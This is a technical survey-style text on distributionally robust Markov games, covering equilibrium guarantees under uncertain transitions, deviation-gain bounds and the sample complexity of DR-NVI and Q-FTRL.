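A robust game can still be hard to solve after it is turned into a regularised one. McMahan and colleagues show that two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards are PPAD-hard to solve, even with one state, one stage and a separate uncertainty set for each joint action. A simple version of their reduction starts from any two-player game with payoff tables $A$ and $B$. Subtracting a large enough constant from each table makes all entries at most 0 without changing the equilibria. The robust game is a zero-sum game in which both agents nominally earn 0,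 but agent 1 allows for any payoff between $A(a)$ and 0, and agent 2 for any payoff between $B(a)$ and 0. Their worst cases are $A(a)$ and $B(a)$, so the robust Nash equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game.

They obtain the same hardness result for games with uncertain transitions, two states and two stages. The reduction sets the size of the uncertainty separately for each joint action and agent, so it does not settle how hard zero-sum games are when a single TV radius applies throughout.

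The problem becomes tractable when each agent's penalty splits into one term that depends only on its own policy and one that depends only on the opponent's. An agent cannot influence the opponent's term, so dropping it changes no best response and leaves a zero-sum regularised game. McMahan and colleagues show that such games can be solved in polynomial time if the penalty terms are strongly convex and easy to compute. In the reduction, the penalty instead multiplies the two agents' probabilities together, which allows the uncertainty to reproduce any general-sum game.

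## What a robust equilibrium guarantees in the real environment

Suppose the agents have settled on a robust CCE $\pi$ and now act in a real environment with transition model $P$. If $P$ lies in agent $i$'s uncertainty set, the agent's expected total reward from obeying satisfies

$$V^{\pi,P}_{i,1}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\dagger}_{i,1}(s).$$

The left inequality holds because the robust value is a minimum over the uncertainty set, and the right one is the equilibrium condition. An obedient agent therefore gets at least its robust value, and no policy that ignores the device could guarantee it more. For an $\varepsilon$-robust CCE, the last term is reduced by $\varepsilon$. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists this guarantee as one of the two benefits of planning for the worst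 case. In the two-stage A/B/D game with radius 0.2, a device that draws (A,A) or (B,B) with equal probability guarantees each agent 0.8, while always playing A guarantees only 0.4.

Both numbers are guarantees, so obeying is not always a best response in the real environment $P$. Even when no other policy has a better guarantee, another policy may earn the agent more under $P$.

### How much an agent can still gain by leaving

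Let $P$ be any model in agent $i$'s set, let $\sigma$ be the agent's best deviation in $P$, and let $Q$ be the model in the set that is worst for $\sigma$. The gain from deviating in $P$ is at most what $\sigma$ earns in $P$ minus what it earns in $Q$, because obeying earns at least $V^\dagger$ in $P$, and $V^\dagger$ is at least what $\sigma$ earns in $Q$.

This compares one policy in two models. Write $W^P_h(s)$ for the value of $\sigma$ from stage $h$ onward in model $P$, with the other agents obeying. The rewards cancel, which leaves

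$$W^P_h(s)-W^Q_h(s)=\mathbb E_a\Big[\sum_{s'}(P_h-Q_h)(s'\mid s,a)\,W^Q_{h+1}(s')+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big(W^P_{h+1}(s')-W^Q_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

The second sum passes the difference on to the next stage. The first sum is the cost of the current stage, and it is at most the TV distance between the two distributions times the span of the next values, meaning the highest minus the lowest. Both distributions lie within $\rho_i$ of the nominal one, so they lie within $2\rho_i$ of each other. After stage $h$ there are $H-h$ rewards between 0 and 1 still to come, so the span is at most $H-h$. Adding up the stages gives

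$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}2\rho_i(H-h)\ =\ \rho_iH(H-1).$$

Every robust CCE is thus an ordinary CCE, up to an error of $\rho_iH(H-1)$, in every model of the set. The bound is half as large in the nominal model, because its distance to $Q$ is at most $\rho_i$ instead of $2\rho_i$. The same proof works for a robust CE if a modification rule replaces $\sigma$.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon and soon becomes useless. Wang's result improves it somewhat. Each robust backup shrinks the span of the next values by a factor of $1-\rho_i$ before the agent adds another reward. The values of $\sigma$ in its worst model are robust values, so their span shrinks in the same way, and the bound in the nominal model becomes $\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\big[1-(1-\rho_i)^k\big]$. The bounds on the gain in the nominal model for a game of ten stages, where the total reward is at most 10, are as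 follows.

| Radius | Simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 5.54 |

For other models in the set these numbers double, so at a radius of 0.2 neither bound says anything there.

If the real environment lies outside the set, but each of its transition distributions is at most $\rho_i+\eta$ from the nominal one, then some model in the set is within $\eta$ of it everywhere. By the same argument, obeying earns at least the robust value minus $\eta H(H-1)/2$. With ten stages and $\eta=0.01$, the agent earns at most 0.45 less than the robust value. Farhat and colleagues expect robust policies to carry over to environments outside the set, and this bound is the part of that expectation one can prove.

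Conversely, every ordinary CCE of the nominal model is a robust CCE up to $\rho_iH(H-1)/2$, because no deviation earns more than obeying in the nominal model, and obeying loses at most this amount between the nominal model and the worst one. If this bound is smaller than the acceptable error, an exact equilibrium of the nominal game is enough and robust planning is unnecessary.

Crespi and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for one-shot games with uncertain payoffs. They define a player's opportunity cost of uncertainty as the extra payoff the player could get by dropping its caution while the others keep their actions. A robust equilibrium is then an approximate Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, with this cost as the error. Conversely, any approximate Nash equilibrium is a robust equilibrium for some choice of uncertainty sets. We therefore learn little from a policy being a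 robust equilibrium unless we know which sets the agents use and why.

### Two agents who both play D

With two stages, the bound cannot be improved. In the A/B/D game with $\rho=0.2$, both agents playing D is a robust equilibrium, but in the nominal model an agent that switches to A gains 0.2, which equals $\rho H(H-1)/2$ for $H=2$. The uncertainty set also contains an environment in which A succeeds against D with probability 0.4, and there the same switch gains 0.4, which equals $\rho H(H-1)$. With three or more stages, the sharper bound is strictly smaller than the simple one, so the simple one is never attained.

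The guarantee holds in this example, but it guarantees only 0. If both agents had played A, each would have been sure of 0.8.

### Where the guarantee needs help

An agent's robust value assumes that the other agents follow the equilibrium, but they may have reason to deviate. Suppose agent 2 can take a certain reward of 0.5 now or a gamble that gives 1 at the next stage with nominal probability 0.6. Agent 1 gets 1 if agent 2 takes the certain reward and 0 otherwise. With an uncertainty radius of 0.2, the gamble guarantees an expected reward of only 0.4, so in the robust equilibrium agent 2 takes the certain reward and agent 1's robust value is 1. If agent 2 then learns that the nominal model is correct, it switches to the gamble, which raises its expected reward by only 0.1 but reduces agent 1's reward from 1 to 0. A bound on an agent's own gain from deviating therefore does not limit how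 much the other agents can lose.

A related complaint is that the agents prepare for environments that cannot all be real. In the contest for a prize, for example, each agent prepares for an environment that favours the other. Each agent's guarantee is separate, so both still hold if the real environment lies in both agents' uncertainty sets. However, a designer who adds up the robust values in such a contest gets a total lower than what the agents earn together in every environment.

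Each agent must also know the joint policy from which the device draws, and Wang's definitions take every radius as known. An agent can compute its own robust value without the other radii, but it needs them to judge whether the others will obey. In the game with risky and safe actions, an agent that underestimates its partner's radius may play risky alone and get 0 when it could have had 0.5. This is less of a problem when one designer trains all the agents in one simulator, and so chooses the radii, than when different owners train them.

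Robustness can make it harder to choose which equilibrium to play. In one of Crespi and colleagues' examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the nominal game has a single equilibrium in which both produce the same amount. With a simple uncertainty set, the game has several equilibria, including some in which the firms produce different amounts. As in ordinary games, a designer can choose among equilibria by adding an objective to the linear program, in this case the one for each local game. The designer can also impose the ordinary CCE inequalities of the nominal model alongside the robust ones, which leaves only policies that are equilibria in both senses. Sometimes no policy satisfies both sets, as in the example with the gamble, where the robust inequalities require agent 2 to take the certain reward and the nominal ones require it to gamble.

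Large radii cause a different problem because they flatten the payoffs. By Wang's rule for spans, the robust values of any two states differ by less than $1/\rho_i$, however long the game. At a radius of 0.2, that is less than five times the maximum one-stage reward even with a hundred stages to go, so the agent gives little weight to consequences that take much longer than five stages to arrive. Nature can also use the radius at every stage. An agent with a radius of 0.2 plans as though each move could land it in the worst state with probability 0.2, and the chance of getting through ten such moves is about 11%, so a radius that looks modest for one move can be extreme for a whole game. A smaller radius helps, and so does the contamination set, which never reduces a small chance of success to zero.

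### Equilibrium in every model at once

An ex-post equilibrium meets a stronger requirement: the policy must be an equilibrium in every model of the uncertainty set. No agent can then gain by deviating, whichever of these models is the real environment. Each agent can also ignore how cautious the others are, as long as every agent's uncertainty set contains the real environment.

Every ex-post equilibrium is also a robust one, because no deviation does better than obeying in the environment that is worst for obeying, and a deviation's own worst case is no better than its result there. The converse is false. In the same game, (D,D) is a robust equilibrium but not an ex-post one, while (A,A) is both. With a radius of 0.2, two agents that both play A succeed with probability at least 0.8 in every model, and an agent that switches to B succeeds with probability at most 0.4. (A,A) remains an ex-post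 equilibrium up to a radius of 0.4.

An ex-post equilibrium may not exist, however, and Crespi and colleagues make this their main argument for the robust concept. In the fishing game, for example, the two cities have different Nash equilibria, so no policy is a Nash equilibrium throughout an uncertainty set that contains both cities. A robust equilibrium always exists for joint-action balls, and by the bound above it is an approximate ex-post equilibrium with an error of at most $\rho H(H-1)$, where $\rho$ is the largest radius. This approximation may be enough when the game is short and the radii are small.

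### Doubt about the device and about the other agents

Robust Markov games allow uncertainty in the transitions but assume the correlation device is exact. Kline and colleagues' refinement of CE for one-shot games instead assumes known payoffs and allows small errors in the device's distribution. In it, all agents base their beliefs about unexpected recommendations on the same perturbed distribution, whereas in older refinements the perturbations come from individual players' mistakes. The refinement shrinks the set of CE, while Moulin and Vial's CCE and a 2022 proposal by Simon Grant and Ronald Stauber enlarge it.

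Applying the refinement to the local game of a robust Markov game fixes some of the problems caused by flattening. In the A/B/D game with $\rho=0.2$, A weakly dominates D in the robust payoffs, so the refinement never recommends D. This rules out (D,D) at every radius in $[0.2, 1)$. The refinement does not help with the gamble, because the certain reward is strictly better in the robust game.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, do without a correlation device. They object that CE and CCE require coordination, do not settle which of many equilibria to play, and may use dominated strategies. Their alternative, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, has agents randomise independently and changes each agent's objective.

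The paper uses convex risk measures to describe agents that are averse to randomness in their opponents' play and, in Markov games, in the environment, but not in their own play. Such a measure never rises when outcomes improve, falls by $m$ when every outcome improves by $m$, and does not penalise diversification. The negative of the robust backup has these properties when outcomes are compared state by state, so the worst-case agent is a special kind of risk-averse agent. Unlike the paper's agents, an agent in a robust Markov game adds no caution about its opponents' mixture. Suppose it plays A in the one-shot A/B/D game against a partner that mixes A and B evenly. It expects 0.6, whereas an agent that allows for a TV error of 0.2 in that mixture counts on only $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.2=0.44$.

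The agents are also boundedly rational, meaning that they tend towards better actions without always choosing the best. Bounded rationality makes the equilibria easy to compute, since risk aversion alone can destroy useful structure in a game. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that no-regret learning finds the equilibrium in every finite one-shot game and every finite-horizon Markov game if the agents are risk-averse and boundedly rational to suitable degrees, which do not depend on the game. They also fit the equilibrium to people's average play in 13 two-player games from earlier experiments, to within 1%, using parameters for which this result holds.

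There is a strong case for using this equilibrium concept to predict how people play. It guarantees an agent less than a robust CCE does, because an agent that sometimes errs by design can gain by not erring. With the usual entropy term, agents even play strictly dominated actions with some small probability, so the criticism of CCE made in the concept's favor partly applies to it too.

### Tests in a changed environment

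The theorems don't show how large the gains and losses are in a typical game, and few experiments measure them. Zhang and colleagues compared their robust learning algorithm with MADDPG, a standard method in which neural networks learn the agents' policies, and with M3DDPG, a variant that guards against changes in the opponents' behaviour. The agents moved in simple two-dimensional worlds, and the experimenters added random noise of level $\lambda$ to the rewards. In one task, an agent tries to occupy a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent held the landmark against an adversary trained with MADDPG, over 25 comparisons of 1,000 episodes each.

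| Noise level | MADDPG agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 10.15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.21 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 5.35 |

The robust agent does far better with noise and far worse without it. Caution alone cannot explain this, because the robust agent's own score doubles when the noise appears. In a task with three predators and one prey, the robust prey escaped slightly better even without noise, with 2.15 touches per episode against 2.31, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

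These experiments show that the robust algorithm learns better from noisy rewards, but not that a finished policy holds up when the environment changes, which is what the guarantee covers. The policies depend only on what the agents observe, so noise in the rewards can change the number of steps only through its effect on training. The physics of the worlds, which determines the transitions, stayed the same.

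Farhat and colleagues compared robust and non-robust learning in a game where two agents with identical rewards each choose a risky or a safe action at the first stage. The next state is worth 1, 0.6 or 0, and the state worth 0 is a trap. If both choose risky, they reach the best state with probability 0.9 and the trap with probability 0.1. If both choose safe, they reach the best state with probability 0.6 and the middle one with probability 0.4. The nominal values are therefore 0.9 and 0.84, and a mismatch is worth 0.65. They trained a robust algorithm with an uncertainty radius of 0.25 and a non-robust one, both aiming at a coarse correlated equilibrium, and averaged the learning curves over ten runs. They then computed the robust value of each learned policy over a range of radii. The non-robust policy was better near radius 0 but fell well behind as the radius grew. The paper plots these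 results but doesn't tabulate them.

For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, one can check the result by hand. At a radius of 0.25, the robust value is about 0.64 if both players choose risky and about 0.70 if both choose safe. Under a KL set, nature cannot use a next state that has zero probability in the nominal model, so the safe pair cannot fall into the trap.

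With full TV balls, both pairs lose exactly the radius, so at radius 0.25 the risky pair still leads, 0.65 to 0.59. The safe pair wins at that radius, with 0.74, only if nature is restricted to next states that are possible in the nominal model. Farhat and colleagues report that the robust policy held up better in their TV experiment too, which suggests that their computation restricted nature in this way. Whether the cautious policy is safer can therefore depend on whether the uncertainty set allows next states that the nominal model rules out.

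The experiment also gives more evidence about how the algorithms choose among equilibria than about equilibrium itself. An agent that deviates alone causes a mismatch, which is worse than either matching pair in both the nominal and the robust game. Both pairs are therefore equilibria in both games, and the two algorithms differed in which one they picked. In a second version of the game, the agents prefer different pairs. The risky pair is nominally worth 0.98 to agent 1 and 0.82 to agent 2, and the safe pair is worth 0.90 and 0.86. Both pairs are again equilibria, and the plots show the same pattern. In both versions, the test measures each policy by its worst case over a set of the same shape as the one used in training. An independent test would fix one changed environment and measure what the agents earn there and what each could gain by deviating.

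Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, report that in a larger general-sum game their robust method withstands shifted transitions substantially better than its non-robust counterpart and stays competitive with an exact robust baseline. Their definition confines nature to the nominal next states, so the results do not carry over to full TV balls. For robust CCE with full TV balls around every joint action, Wang gives theorems but no experiments.

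## Learning by estimating every joint action

So far, the agents have known the nominal model. In practice they often have only a simulator, which returns a random next state for any stage, state and joint action they choose. Shi and colleagues proposed the most direct way to learn a robust equilibrium from a simulator. The learner samples every joint action in every state, estimates the nominal model from the samples, and solves the robust game for that estimate.

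Their algorithm, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), had the best guarantee for joint-action TV balls in 2024. Wang has since removed the factor for the number of joint actions for robust CCE. But of the simulator methods Wang compares, only DR-NVI also covers robust CE.

### The algorithm

The learner fixes the sampling plan in advance. For every stage $h$, state $s$ and joint action $a$, it draws $N$ next states from the simulator and builds an empirical model by setting $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ to the fraction of draws that landed in $s'$. It then works backwards from the last stage, starting with $\hat V_{i,H+1}=0$, and does the following at each stage $h$.

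1. For every agent, state and joint action, it computes the robust payoff
$$\hat g_{i,h}(s,a)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat V_{i,h+1}\big),$$
using the clipping formula.
2. In every state, it solves the one-shot game with these payoffs for a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE, and stores the solution as $\hat\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$.
3. It sets $\hat V_{i,h}(s)=\sum_a\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\,\hat g_{i,h}(s,a)$ and passes these values back to stage $h-1$.

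The backward construction described earlier makes $\hat\pi$ an exact robust equilibrium of the empirical game, so any equilibrium gap in the true game comes from sampling error.

Such a gap can arise in the game with risky and safe actions. Suppose both agents have a radius of 0.32. If both play risky, they succeed with nominal probability 0.8, which guarantees each agent 0.48. With 100 samples, the estimate of that probability has a standard deviation of 0.04. If 84 of the draws succeed, the estimated guarantee is 0.52, which is more than the 0.5 from playing safe, so DR-NVI may return the policy in which both agents play risky. In the true game, either agent could then raise its guarantee from 0.48 to 0.5 by playing safe, so the policy has a gap of 0.02.

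### The number of samples

Let $\rho_{\min}$ be the smallest radius of any agent. Shi and colleagues prove that DR-NVI returns an $\varepsilon$-robust equilibrium of the chosen kind with high probability if the total number of samples is at least of order

$$\frac{S H^3\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H,\frac1{\rho_{\min}}\Big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Every radius must be positive, and $\varepsilon$ may be at most $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}}$. This condition is mild. With 100 stages and a smallest radius of 0.2, it allows any error up to about 2.2 in a game whose total reward can reach 100.

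There are $HS\prod_iA_i$ combinations of stage, state and joint action, so each needs on the order of $H^2\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The best earlier guarantee came from P2MPO, an algorithm by Jose Blanchet and co-workers for learning from recorded data. Its bound, translated to the simulator setting, is of order $S^4(\prod_iA_i)^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is at least $S^3(\prod_iA_i)^2$ times the new total.

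### Why a larger radius can reduce the count

The bound falls as $\rho_{\min}$ rises above $1/H$, even though a larger radius means more uncertainty. This happens because each robust backup shrinks the span of the values, which also sharpened the earlier bound on the gain from deviating. Shi and colleagues prove the bound as follows.

Let $M_h$ and $m_h$ be the highest and lowest robust values of agent $i$ over all states at stage $h$. Whatever the agents do, nature can move a probability of $\rho_i$ to the state worth $m_{h+1}$, so no robust backup exceeds $(1-\rho_i)M_{h+1}+\rho_im_{h+1}$. No backup is below $m_{h+1}$ either. The reward adds between 0 and 1, and therefore

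$$M_h-m_h\ \le\ 1+(1-\rho_i)(M_{h+1}-m_{h+1}).$$

The difference is zero after the last stage. Applying the inequality $H$ times gives

$$M_1-m_1\ \le\ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(1-\rho_i)^k=\frac{1-(1-\rho_i)^H}{\rho_i}\ \le\ \min\Big\{H,\frac1{\rho_i}\Big\}.$$

A game with two states attains the first of these bounds. One state gives a reward of 1 per stage and the other gives 0, and under the nominal model the game never leaves its current state. With 100 stages, the good state is worth 100 more than the bad one. With a radius of 0.2, nature moves the game from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.2 at every stage, and the difference drops to 5.

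The learner estimates an average of next-state values, and the error in that average grows with the spread of the values. Adding the same constant to every value causes no error. The learner therefore needs fewer samples when the values have a smaller span.

For ordinary Markov games, Shi and colleagues convert earlier results to the same sampling plan and obtain a bound of order $SH^4\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. The table compares the two bounds for a game of 100 stages in which all agents have the same radius.

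| Radius | Largest possible span | $\min\{H,1/\rho\}$ | Robust bound as a share of the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.4 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 20 | 1/5 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 1/20 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1/50 |

The agent with the smallest radius determines the factor. If four agents have a radius of 0.2 and a fifth has a radius of 0.01, the bound is as large as for an ordinary game.

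The saving also depends on requiring the same absolute error in both games. With 100 stages and a radius of 0.2, an error of 1 is a fifth of the largest possible difference in value between two states (the span) in the robust game, but only a hundredth in the ordinary game. If the error must instead be a fixed fraction of the largest span, the number of samples scales as $H^2$ in the ordinary game and $H^3\rho$ in the robust one. In this example, the robust game then goes from needing 20 times fewer samples than the ordinary game to needing 20 times more.

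The argument also depends on the full TV ball. If nature could choose only next states that are possible under the nominal model, it could not move the agent out of the good state, which would still be worth 100. The bound is loose at a radius of 1 because, as Wang observes, the learner then needs no samples.

### The upper-bound proof

Let $\sigma$ be agent $i$'s best deviation from $\hat\pi$ in the true game. Write $V^\sigma$ for the agent's true robust value when it deviates in this way, and $\hat V^\sigma$ for the value of the same deviation in the empirical game. The gain from deviating splits into three differences:

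$$V^{\sigma}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\sigma}-\hat V^{\sigma}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\sigma}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle difference is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is an equilibrium of the empirical game. The gap is therefore at most the sum of the other two differences, each of which is the error from evaluating a single policy in the empirical game instead of the true one. In the example above, the three differences are 0, −0.02 and 0.04, which add up to the gap of 0.02.

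For a CE, $\sigma$ is the best modification rule and the rest of the proof is the same, so the CE bound equals the CCE bound. Once the learner has estimated every joint action, it can evaluate a deviation that depends on the recommendation as accurately as one that does not. V-learning's bound is larger for a CE than for a CCE by a factor of a single agent's action count.

The proof next bounds the error in a single backup. In the clipping formula, the term $\rho\alpha$ is the same for the true and the estimated distribution, so the two backups differ by at most the largest error in the clipped average over all clipping levels $\alpha$. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, limits the error at one level to roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/N}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the next-state value. Applying the inequality on a fine grid of levels extends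 the bound to all levels and adds only a logarithmic factor. The resulting bound has no factor of $S$, although the learner estimates $S$ probabilities for each combination.

Bernstein's inequality requires that the next-state values do not depend on the samples the learner averages. This holds because the learner draws separate samples for every stage and computes the values for stage $h+1$ using only samples from stage $h+1$ onward.

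Errors at later stages reach the first stage as averages along the path the game takes under a worst-case model. The total error is thus at most about the sum over stages of the expected $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_h/N}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{N}\sum_{h}\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}_h]} .$$

Let $R=\min\{H,1/\rho_i\}$ be the bound on the span. Each variance could be as large as $R^2/4$, so one might expect the sum to be of order $HR^2$. In fact it is only of order $HR$, because a game cannot have large surprises at every stage. To see this, let $W_h$ be the robust value at stage $h$ minus the lowest value at that stage, so that $0\le W_h\le R$. Under the worst-case model, $W_h$ equals the expected $W_{h+1}$ plus a term $c_h$ that is at most 1. The variance then satisfies

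$$\mathrm{Var}_h=\mathbb E[W_{h+1}^2]-(W_h-c_h)^2\ \le\ \mathbb E[W_{h+1}^2]-W_h^2+2W_h .$$

When one adds the stages, the squares cancel in pairs, and what remains is at most $2HR$.

The samples come from the nominal model, but the calculation above uses the worst-case model. The two distributions are within $\rho_i$ of each other, so their variances differ by at most a constant times $\rho_iR^2$. Since $\rho_iR\le1$, this is at most a constant times $R$, and the sum keeps the same order.

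The total error is therefore of order $\sqrt{H^2R/N}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N\approx H^2R/\varepsilon^2$, and multiplying by the number of combinations gives the theorem. The accuracy condition is there because the proof must replace estimated values with true ones inside one of the variances, which works if $N$ is at least $16H^2$ times a logarithm. For errors within the stated limit, the main requirement on $N$ already ensures this, up to a constant.

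### The lower bound

Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in most respects. If a learner has fewer independent samples than a small constant times

$$\frac{SH^3\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H,\frac1{\rho_{\min}}\Big\},$$

then there is a game on which its policy has a gap above $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/8. This holds for a robust Nash equilibrium, a robust CE and a robust CCE. The theorem requires at least 12 stages and radii bounded away from 1. As Shi and colleagues state it, $\varepsilon$ may be as large as 1 unless the radius is below order $1/H$, in which case $\varepsilon$ must also be at most of order $1/H$.

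The proof uses games in which agent 1 has the most actions and the smallest radius, and every other agent has a single action. All three kinds of equilibrium then reduce to an optimal robust policy for agent 1, so any lower bound for single-agent robust planning applies.

The hard single-agent problem consists of many separate pairs of states $x$ and $y$, similar to the two-state game above. State $y$ gives a reward of 1 per stage, and the game nominally stays there. State $x$ gives no reward, but one of its two actions leads to $y$ with probability $p$ and the other with the slightly lower probability $p-\Delta$. The better action can change from stage to stage according to a hidden pattern. The possible patterns differ from one another in at least an eighth of the stages, so knowing a nearly optimal policy is enough to identify the true pattern. By Fano's inequality, a result from information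 theory, a learner with too few samples cannot identify it reliably.

A rough calculation reproduces the bound. For a radius $\rho$ above order $1/H$, the construction sets $p$ just above $\rho$, so that nature can remove almost all of the chance of reaching $y$. State $y$ is worth about $1/\rho$ more than $x$, so choosing the worse action at a constant fraction of the stages loses about $H\Delta/\rho$ in value. This loss equals $\varepsilon$ when $\Delta\approx\rho\varepsilon/H$. Telling the two probabilities apart takes about $p/\Delta^2\approx H^2/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$ samples. The learner must do this at each of $H$ stages, which gives $H^3/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$ samples for each state and action. For smaller radii, $p$ is of order $1/H$ and $y$ is worth about $H$ more than $x$, and the same calculation gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

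The construction uses about $2SA_1$ states with two actions each instead of $S$ states with $A_1$ actions, so strictly speaking it bounds the sample complexity per state-action pair.

The upper and lower bounds have the same dependence on $S$, $H$, $\varepsilon$ and $\rho_{\min}$, and differ only in their dependence on the number of actions. They match when only one agent has a choice of actions, so DR-NVI is optimal up to logarithmic factors for single-agent robust planning with a finite horizon. The lower bound leaves open whether the number of samples must grow with the product of the agents' action counts when several agents have choices, because only one agent has a choice in the hard games it uses.

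### Five agents with ten actions each

Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, while their action counts add up to 50 and the largest is 10. DR-NVI's bound contains the number of joint actions and the lower bound contains the largest action count, so the two numbers differ by a factor of 10,000. A sixth agent with ten actions would raise the number of joint actions to one million and the sum to 60, but leave the maximum at 10. The sum appears in the guarantees of some methods that sample adaptively, such as Q-FTRL for ordinary Markov games.

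The constants are also large in the proof, which bounds the gap by $36\sqrt{H^2\min\{H,1/\rho_{\min}\}\,L/N}$, where $L$ is a logarithm that depends on the size of the game and the allowed failure probability. Suppose the five agents play a game with ten states and ten stages, all have a radius of 0.2, and they want a gap of at most 0.5 with probability 95%. Then $L$ is about 42, and $N$ is about 109 million samples for each of the ten million combinations. The theorem describes how the required number of samples grows, but it doesn't realistically estimate how many to collect.

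DR-NVI samples every joint action because the learner does not know in advance which ones an equilibrium will use. Checking a given equilibrium can require far fewer joint actions. Germano and Lugosi's result implies that each one-shot game here has a CE that uses at most 451 joint actions. From each of these, a deviation by one agent can lead to 45 others, so the learner needs the payoffs of at most $451\times46=20{,}746$ joint actions to check the equilibrium, about a fifth of the total. For ten agents with five actions each, the same calculation gives 8,241 out of nearly ten million.

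### The cost of solving the one-shot games

The sample bound is the same for Nash equilibrium, CE and CCE, but the second step of the algorithm is PPAD-hard for Nash and requires only solving a linear program for CE and CCE. For this reason, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), which also studies learning from a simulator, aims for an approximate CCE.

In the five-agent game, the linear program has 100,000 unknown probabilities, with 450 inequalities for a CE and 50 for a CCE. The learner solves one such program for each state at each stage. An approximate solver is enough, because an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$ in each one-shot game adds at most $H\varepsilon_0$ to the gap.

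## Learning without listing the joint actions

DR-NVI samples every joint action because it estimates the whole game before solving any part of it. An agent that learns by repeated play needs only the average payoff of each of its own actions against the others' current strategies, which it can estimate by drawing the others' actions at random. The error of this estimate depends on the number of draws, not on the number of joint actions.

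Worst-case payoffs make this harder because the worst case of an average generally differs from the average of the worst cases. Three algorithms handle this difference, each for a different uncertainty set, and all are modeled on a method for ordinary Markov games.

### Q-FTRL in an ordinary Markov game

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, give each agent its own learner. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, uses a simulator and works from the last stage to the first. When it starts on stage $h$, it has already fixed an estimate $\hat V_{i,h+1}(s)$ of every agent's value in every state of the next stage. In each of the $K$ rounds that follow, agent $i$ goes through every state $s$ and each of its own actions $b$.

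1. It draws the other agents' actions from their current strategies and asks the simulator for one next state $s'$ under the resulting joint action $a$.
2. It computes the sample payoff $q(b)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+\hat V_{i,h+1}(s')$.
3. It updates a running average of these payoffs, $Q(b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_k)\,Q(b)+\alpha_k\,q(b)$.

For the next round, the agent plays each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta Q(b)}$. Under this rule, an instance of "follow the regularized leader" (FTRL), the agent plays the actions that have done best more often but keeps randomising. For example, with $\eta=2$ and running averages of 5 and 4.5, it plays the two actions 73% and 27% of the time. The rate $\alpha_k$ starts at 1 and falls, and recent rounds count most.

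The final policy mixes the strategies from all $K$ rounds. At each visit to a state, the device picks a round with probability equal to its weight in the running average, and every agent independently draws an action from its strategy in that round. Their actions are correlated because the agents all use the same round. Unlike V-learning's output, this policy is Markov, because the algorithm finishes stage $h+1$ before it starts stage $h$.

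The algorithm also passes a value estimate back to the previous stage. The estimate is the weighted average of the sample payoffs plus a bonus, which keeps sampling error from hiding a profitable deviation.

Each round uses $\sum_iA_i$ samples per state. With five agents and ten actions each, that is 50 samples, against 100,000 joint actions. Because an agent sees a sample payoff for every one of its actions, the number of rounds depends on the action counts only through a logarithm. Li and colleagues prove that a $K$ of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for an $\varepsilon$-CCE, which gives a total of order

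$$\frac{H^4S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. They also prove a lower bound with $\max_iA_i$ in place of the sum. The two differ by at most a factor of the number of agents, so Q-FTRL is optimal up to logarithms when that number is fixed.

V-learning's guarantee translates to $H^6S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, since each episode has $H$ steps. Li and colleagues need fewer samples by a factor of $H^2$, although V-learning has to reach states by playing. They get this reduction from a regret bound that depends on the payoffs' variance as well as their range. As in the analysis of DR-NVI, the total variance across stages is smaller than the sum of the bounds on each stage's variance.

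### Why one sample is not enough for TV balls

Q-FTRL needs the sample payoff in step 2 to be right on average. The payoff may be far off in any one round, but errors of both signs cancel over $K$ rounds. A bias has the same sign in every round, so more rounds do not remove it.

For TV balls, Wang shows that every payoff computed from a single next state is biased for some transition. In the earlier example, the next states are worth 0 and 1 and the radius is 1/2. A rule must assign one number to the bad state and another to the good one. These numbers have to be 0 and 1/2 for the rule to be correct both when the transition always leads to the bad state and when it always leads to the good one. For a transition that leads to each state half the time, the rule then gives 1/4 on average instead of the correct 0.

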